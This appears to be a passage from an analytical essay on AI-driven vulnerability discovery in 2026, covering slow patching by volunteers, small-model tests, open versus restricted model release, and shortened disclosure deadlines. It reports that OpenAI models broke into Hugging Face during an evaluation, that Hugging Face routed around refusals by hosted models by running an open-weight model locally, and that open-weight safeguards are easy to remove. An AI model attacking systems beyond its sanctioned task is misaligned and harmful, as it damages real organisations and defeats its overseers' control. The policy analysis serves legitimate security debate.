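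Vendors repaired their own code much faster. Anthropic's business customers used one of its public models to patch over 2,100 vulnerabilities in three weeks. Anthropic says this is largely because companies fix their own programs, while volunteers maintain much free software. Some volunteers asked Anthropic to send its reports more slowly.

This is a problem for a simple version of Linus's law. Anyone can inspect free software, and Mythos inspected it very thoroughly, but the repairs still had to wait for a few people. Torvalds thought finding a bug was harder than fixing it. The opposite now seems true for projects where a model keeps finding bugs and only one or two volunteers fix them.

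### Warning without details

In April, Anthropic could not describe thousands of unpatched flaws. When a company claims to have found flaws but gives no details, others can reply, as Intel did to Ferguson, that the danger is only theoretical. Anthropic therefore published a hash of each finding. A hash is a short string of characters that a computer calculates from a document. Nobody can work back from a good hash to the document, but changing one letter of the document changes the hash completely. When Anthropic later publishes a report, anyone can calculate its hash and check that it matches the earlier one, which confirms that the company had already written the report when it published the hash.

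The method proves when Anthropic had a finding, but not that the finding is correct or serious. Readers can't judge that until the finding is published. VulnCheck, a security company, checked the public list about three weeks after it opened and found 27 patched flaws, although Anthropic had counted 88 public advisories. The FreeBSD flaw that Anthropic had showcased in April was missing from the list then, but it had been added by November, along with many others.

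### AISLE's test of small models

Many commentators doubted that Mythos was as exceptional as Anthropic implied. The evidence they cited most came from AISLE, a company that builds a competing system for finding and patching flaws. In *AI Cybersecurity After Mythos*, Stanislav Fort, AISLE's chief scientist, describes how the company gave small, cheap models the relevant code for flaws from Anthropic's announcement. It tried eight models on the flaw in FreeBSD, a free operating system, and all eight detected it. Anyone can download the weights of six of them. The smallest of the eight uses 3.6 billion weights at a time and costs 11 cents per million tokens (the word fragments that models read and write). Schneier was among those who quoted the result, according to *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overstated*.

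The main limit of the test is that AISLE had already done the searching. It isolated the faulty function, a short piece of an enormous program, told the models what the function was for, and asked whether it was secure. Mythos had started from the whole program. The models AISLE tested made one attempt without tools and did not have to prove that the flaw was real. Fort acknowledges that their results are an upper limit on what the same models would achieve if they searched on their own.

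The eight models did much worse on the 27-year-old OpenBSD bug. One model, which uses 5.1 billion weights at a time, worked out the whole problem, and a second came close. A third, which had rated the FreeBSD flaw as critical, called the faulty OpenBSD code robust. Fort concludes that security ability is jagged, meaning that a model can be excellent at one task and very bad at a similar one, and that a model's size does not predict which tasks it will do well.

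After a reader asked whether the models could tell when a flaw had been fixed, AISLE gave six of them the corrected FreeBSD function three times each. They wrongly called it vulnerable in 12 of the 18 runs, and only one model was right every time. This weakens the headline result, because a model that calls all code vulnerable will detect every flaw.

False alarms matter far more when somebody searches a whole program. Suppose a program has 20,000 functions, ten of which contain a serious flaw. A model that flags all ten and 1 per cent of the sound functions produces about 210 alarms. If it flags two-thirds of the sound functions, the rate at which AISLE's models flagged the corrected function, it produces more than 13,000. The rate across a whole program is likely to be lower, because a freshly corrected function looks much like a faulty one and AISLE's question encouraged suspicion. Fort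 thinks the surrounding system, which selects the code and checks each alarm, therefore matters more than the model.

AISLE later answered part of the objection. AISLE's *System Over Model* describes a simple scanner that searched code without anyone selecting passages first. The scanner repeatedly detected the FreeBSD flaw with models as small as the one in the first test. AISLE already knew about that flaw, so the better evidence is that the scanner also found new bugs that FreeBSD's maintainers confirmed.

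If AISLE is right, a determined attacker can build a fairly good finder from models that are already public, which supports Premise 1. But defenders can build one too, which weakens the case for releasing Mythos. Mythos mostly adds the ability to turn a flaw into a working exploit, and Fort agrees that small models fall short there. He considers that ability less relevant to defence, and if he is right, withholding it hurts attackers more than defenders. Defenders still lose something, because an exploit is the surest proof that a report is not a false alarm.

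### Closed programs that models can read

Companies that sell closed software usually deliver only compiled code, which computers run, and keep the programmers' source code secret. Experts can work out what compiled code does, but it takes them a long time. Hugging Face's *AI and the Future of Cybersecurity* (2026), published two weeks after the Mythos announcement, argues that AI models increasingly help with this, so hiding the source code protects a program less than it used to. Anthropic seems to consider this ability useful, since it expected its partners to test compiled programs with Mythos.

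By Anderson's formula, the attacker in the earlier example needed 50,000 hours instead of 10,000 when hiding the source made bugs five times as hard to find. If models cut that factor to 1.25, he needs 12,500 hours. Secrecy then gives the vendor only a small advantage, and the vendor still loses the help of outsiders who would have read the code.

Hugging Face concludes that openness is the better defence. It describes security as a race to detect a flaw, verify it, coordinate the response and distribute the patch. An open project can share each stage among many people, while a closed vendor does everything itself. Hugging Face adds that companies may be making their closed code worse by using AI to write it quickly and rewarding engineers for the number of features they deliver. But the figures from Glasswing suggest that verifying and patching are the slow stages for open projects too,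 and that a vendor with paid staff can do them faster.

The argument is strongest against closed software and does not carry over directly to closed models. Someone who buys a compiled program has a copy to study, but users of a hosted model receive only its answers, and better tools for reading compiled code do not help them obtain the weights.

Hugging Face's example also raises a problem, because much closed code runs in old equipment that nobody maintains, such as factory controllers and home routers. As models learn to read this code, attackers will find flaws that no vendor will patch. Publishing the source might let volunteers write a patch, but someone would still have to install it on each device. Releasing a model that is better at finding flaws would help the owners only if they could replace the equipment, isolate it from the internet or switch it off.

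### The case for wider access

In *Claude Mythos and misguided open-weight fearmongering*, published in Interconnects, Nathan Lambert objected to calls to restrict open models. He wrote that people had also predicted disaster from GPT-2 and GPT-4, and that both waves of alarm had passed. He thought most attackers would be unable to run a model like Mythos, which he guessed had about 8 trillion weights and would need around a hundred specialised processors, at some $10,000 a day. Closed laboratories also keep a lead of perhaps 6 to 18 months over open models, which he considered a good balance between safety and openness. Above all, he did not want the security of essential systems everywhere to depend on one private company's judgement.

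Lambert granted that hacking might be the point at which releasing weights becomes "morally grey", and that he did not know how much defenders could repair with a few months of private access. Part of his argument has weakened since, because the cost of running a model protects people only until someone makes a smaller one that does the same work. In August Z.ai published GLM-5.3, which has 320 billion weights, a twenty-fifth of the size he had guessed for Mythos, and Axios described its hacking skill as close to that of American models.

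In *Banning Mythos represents a basic misunderstanding of AI cybersecurity*, Joshua Saxe argued that attackers did not need new flaws because they could already get in through old ones. During his long career in the security industry, companies he worked for regularly hired testers to break into their systems, and the testers succeeded alarmingly often. If a shortage of new flaws, or zero-days, had been holding attackers back, he reasoned, AI should have produced a flood of break-ins, and it had not. He wrote that defenders have far more work than their staff can do. He hoped each security engineer might one day direct a hundred AI agents that find and repair weaknesses, but thought this would happen only if students, volunteers and ordinary companies could experiment with the best models.

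He also appealed to history. People had feared strong encryption in the 1990s, and later Metasploit and other security testing tools, but each time the view that such tools help defenders prevailed. He promised to change his mind if the evidence changed.

The absence of a flood of break-ins is reasonable evidence that AI had not yet transformed attacks. It is weaker evidence of what would follow a release, because the strongest models were restricted at the time. Metasploit is also an imperfect precedent, since each of its exploits stops working once the owner installs the patch. Saxe himself, in *GLM-5.2, not Mythos, is the real security emergency*, warned that an open model now let attackers run long, complex security tasks without anyone watching, and predicted a black market in access to such models. The two essays are compatible if attackers lack labour rather than secret flaws. But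 then an open model gives both attackers and defenders the labour they lack, and his conclusion depends on defenders using it better.

A contributor to Lawfare, an American website on law and national security, similarly argues that routine hacking no longer requires the best models, because open-weight models are good enough and their safeguards are easy to remove. This supports Premise 1 for routine break-ins, but leaves open how much the best models would help attackers against well-defended targets.

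Andrew Ng, the computer scientist who founded DeepLearning.AI, has long argued more generally that the law should regulate applications of a technology rather than the technology itself. Opposing a California AI safety bill in 2024, he gave the example of an electric motor, which can go into a blender, a dialysis machine or a guided bomb. Mythos fits this comparison fairly well, because Anthropic did not train it for security work. Its skill came from training in coding, reasoning and working independently, according to *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries*, another article in *The Batch*. Limiting models' hacking ability could therefore also make them worse at programming. But Ng's rule relies on punishing misuse, and attackers abroad or in hiding are hard to punish. A motor is also only one component of a bomb, whereas a model that finds a flaw and writes the exploit has done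 most of the attacker's work.

### The case for holding back

The strongest argument for restricting release is that vendors patch slowly. When Anthropic announced Mythos, vendors had yet to deal with 99 per cent of the flaws it had found. Had Anthropic published the weights that day, anyone with enough computing power could have repeated the search and found many of the same flaws before the vendors knew about them. A maintainer has to repair every serious flaw in a program because an attacker needs only one.

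Anthropic said that no company, itself included, had safeguards strong enough to prevent serious misuse of such a model. Willison (2026), in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing—restricting Claude Mythos to security researchers—sounds necessary*, agreed with the decision to restrict it. He is an independent developer who later sympathized with the worries behind the industry's open letter, so he is not a partisan of closed models. After GLM-5.3 launched, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, publicly warned about open-weight models with advanced hacking skills, though OpenAI sells a closed alternative.

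Slow patching also limits what restricting a model can achieve. If maintainers need years to work through the reports and rivals need a year or less to build a comparable model, no plausible window is long enough for maintainers to finish. The window still helps if defenders use it for the flaws that matter most, since one severe flaw in a program that billions of devices use is worth more effort than hundreds of minor ones in programs that few people run. Anthropic gives severe flaws priority, but a short window may not be enough even for those. Z.ai's two-week window matched the average time Anthropic had reported for patching a serious bug, so a vendor who learned of one on the first day could have expected to finish the patch just as the weights came out, leaving users no time to install it.

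Another weakness of Glasswing is how Anthropic divided the funding. It offered up to $100 million in use of its own model, which helps to find flaws and can help to write patches. It gave $4 million to organisations that support the people who have to check and publish those patches. If repair is the bottleneck, as Anthropic says, the $4 million is probably the more useful subsidy.

### The investigation at Hugging Face

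The July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face tested how well defenders can use AI during an attack. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reports that its monitoring, which uses a language model to pick out suspicious signals, detected the intrusion. The company then needed to work out from more than 17,000 recorded events what the attackers had done and when, which passwords and access codes they had reached, and which of their actions were decoys.

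Its staff first sent the records to leading commercial models. The providers' safeguards blocked the requests because the records contained real attack commands and the safeguards could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker. According to *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face*, the models were Claude Opus and Fable. The team then ran GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from Z.ai, on its own computers. The model finished in hours an analysis that would usually take days, and the stolen access codes in the records never left the company.

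Hugging Face did not know at first which model had attacked it. Five days later, OpenAI (2026) acknowledged that its own models were responsible and had attacked during an evaluation. Withholding those models' weights had not prevented the harm, and a model that anyone could download was useful in investigating it.

This case shows that safeguards can fail a legitimate defender at the worst moment, and that an open model of mid-2026 was good enough for a real investigation, but it doesn't show how often either happens. Nobody ran the same records through a hosted model with the safeguards relaxed, so we don't know whether GLM-5.2 did the work better or worse than a hosted model would have. Hugging Face has not published a check of GLM-5.2's accuracy. It is also an unusual victim. Its business depends on open models, and it has its own specialists and powerful computers, so it could do an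 investigation that a clinic could not.

The case is also less relevant to the release of models that find vulnerabilities than it may appear. Hugging Face needed a model to read and explain the attack records, not to discover new flaws or write exploits. Like Commey, the company concluded only that defenders should have a vetted model of their own ready, and it stated that this was "not an argument against safety measures on hosted models". Commey's alternative is to arrange special access with a provider in advance. This would deal with the refusals, but the company would still have to send its stolen access codes to the provider.

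### Shorter deadlines

In November 2026 two of the best-known finders of software flaws changed their rules, and both gave AI as the reason. Google's Project Zero announced on 13 November that it would publish details of a flaw 90 days after reporting it, whether or not the vendor had a patch. It abolished the 30 extra days it used to allow after a patch and the grace period for vendors whose patch was nearly ready. According to Help Net Security's *Google Project Zero will disclose bugs after 90 days, fixed or not* (2026), the deadline will fall to 60 days in February 2027 and 30 days in January 2028.

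Three days later, Anthropic's *Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines* (2026) shortened the company's own deadline from 90 days to 30 for serious flaws and 45 for others, starting with reports made from 1 January 2027. The company argued that the old deadlines assumed that fixes were made at human speed and that nobody else was likely to find the same bug. Models can now help to write fixes, and when one model finds a bug, another is increasingly likely to find it too.

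Rediscovery has a large effect on how dangerous it is to wait. Herr, Schneier and Morris estimated in 2017 that others found up to 20 per cent of flaws within a year. If the rate is constant, the chance that someone else finds a flaw before the deadline is:

| Chance of rediscovery within a year | Within 90 days | Within 30 days |
|---|---|---|
| 6% | 1.5% | 0.5% |
| 20% | 5% | 2% |
| 80% (invented) | 33% | 12% |

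At the older rates of rediscovery, a vendor could take 90 days to fix a flaw with little risk. If AI has raised the yearly rate to about 80 per cent, someone else would find one flaw in three within those 90 days. Neither organisation has published a rate. Anthropic says only that it is seeing more rediscovery. The duplicates in its own records are weak evidence of this, because they come from one company's models searching the same code.

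In Arora, Telang and Xu's model, the best deadline is also shorter when flaws are easier to find, but not shorter than the vendor can profitably meet. Anthropic's claim about faster fixes therefore matters as much as its claim about rediscovery, and the evidence for faster fixes is mixed. Companies with paid engineers patched thousands of flaws in weeks, while volunteers had patched about one report in eight by November. Anthropic also had not been enforcing its existing 90-day deadline before it announced a stricter one. It admitted that some serious flaws had passed the 90-day deadline without publication, and it gave their maintainers 30 more days.

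Project Zero and Anthropic disagree about whether to keep a flaw's technical details secret after a patch is released. Anthropic will still wait 30 days before publishing full details, down from 45, so that users have time to install the patch. Project Zero considers such a delay nearly useless, because attackers with AI models can work out the flaw from the patch almost at once, and thinks it gives users a false sense of safety. Its argument extends what Arora and his colleagues found in 2006, that patching a secret flaw was followed by a burst of attacks. If Project Zero is right, releasing a patch now effectively discloses the flaw, and users can protect themselves only by installing the patch quickly.

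Project Zero and Anthropic also treat severity differently. Project Zero ignores it, reasoning that a severe flaw is no easier for attackers to find than a mild one. Anthropic allows less time for severe flaws. Expected damage depends on the chance of discovery and the harm that follows, so there is a good case for Anthropic's distinction. The distinction would make little difference to Project Zero, which reports only substantial flaws.

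Vendors told Project Zero that a sudden change would hand unpatched flaws to attackers. They also feared having to fix the bugs it reported before worse ones reported by others. Infosecurity Magazine's *Google Project Zero to Cut Disclosure Deadline to 30 Days by 2028* adds that some vendors might stop trying. In ITPro's *Companies will be given 30-day patch deadlines*, security researcher Marcus Hutchins likewise predicted that volunteer maintainers "are just going to burn out and give up". ITPro also cites VulnCheck's count of 100,000 vulnerabilities in 2026 by mid-November, more than twice the total for 2025.

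Poor reports add to the burden. Maintainers told Anthropic that they were receiving a deluge of worthless bug reports written with AI, and Fort blames such reports for the end of the reward programme at curl, a free program that transfers data over the internet. Anthropic promises that a person will normally check its reports before they are sent, that it will suggest patches where it can, and that it will agree a sustainable pace with a project before sending it many findings. Project Zero, by contrast, has dropped rules that require negotiation with vendors because those rules had become unmanageable. It now finds several flaws a week in products where it used to find a few a year.

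Those who install patches also have to hurry. Ivan Milenkovic of the security company Qualys told Infosecurity Magazine that an organisation that patches monthly is now slower than disclosure. Clinics that run their own copies of the booking software and update them once a month will be exposed for weeks after some patches are released, because attackers can use a model to work out the vulnerability from the patch.

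Attackers are building such tools too. Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic Cuts Disclosure Deadline to 30 Days For Serious Bugs* reports that in November Google's threat researchers found an exposed server with an automated system for researching vulnerabilities and turning them into weapons. The discovery does not show how often such attempts succeed. Anthropic's 30-day rule takes effect a year before Project Zero's, so Anthropic's public totals for 2027 should be the first indication of whether a shorter deadline makes maintainers patch faster or lets attackers learn of more unpatched flaws.
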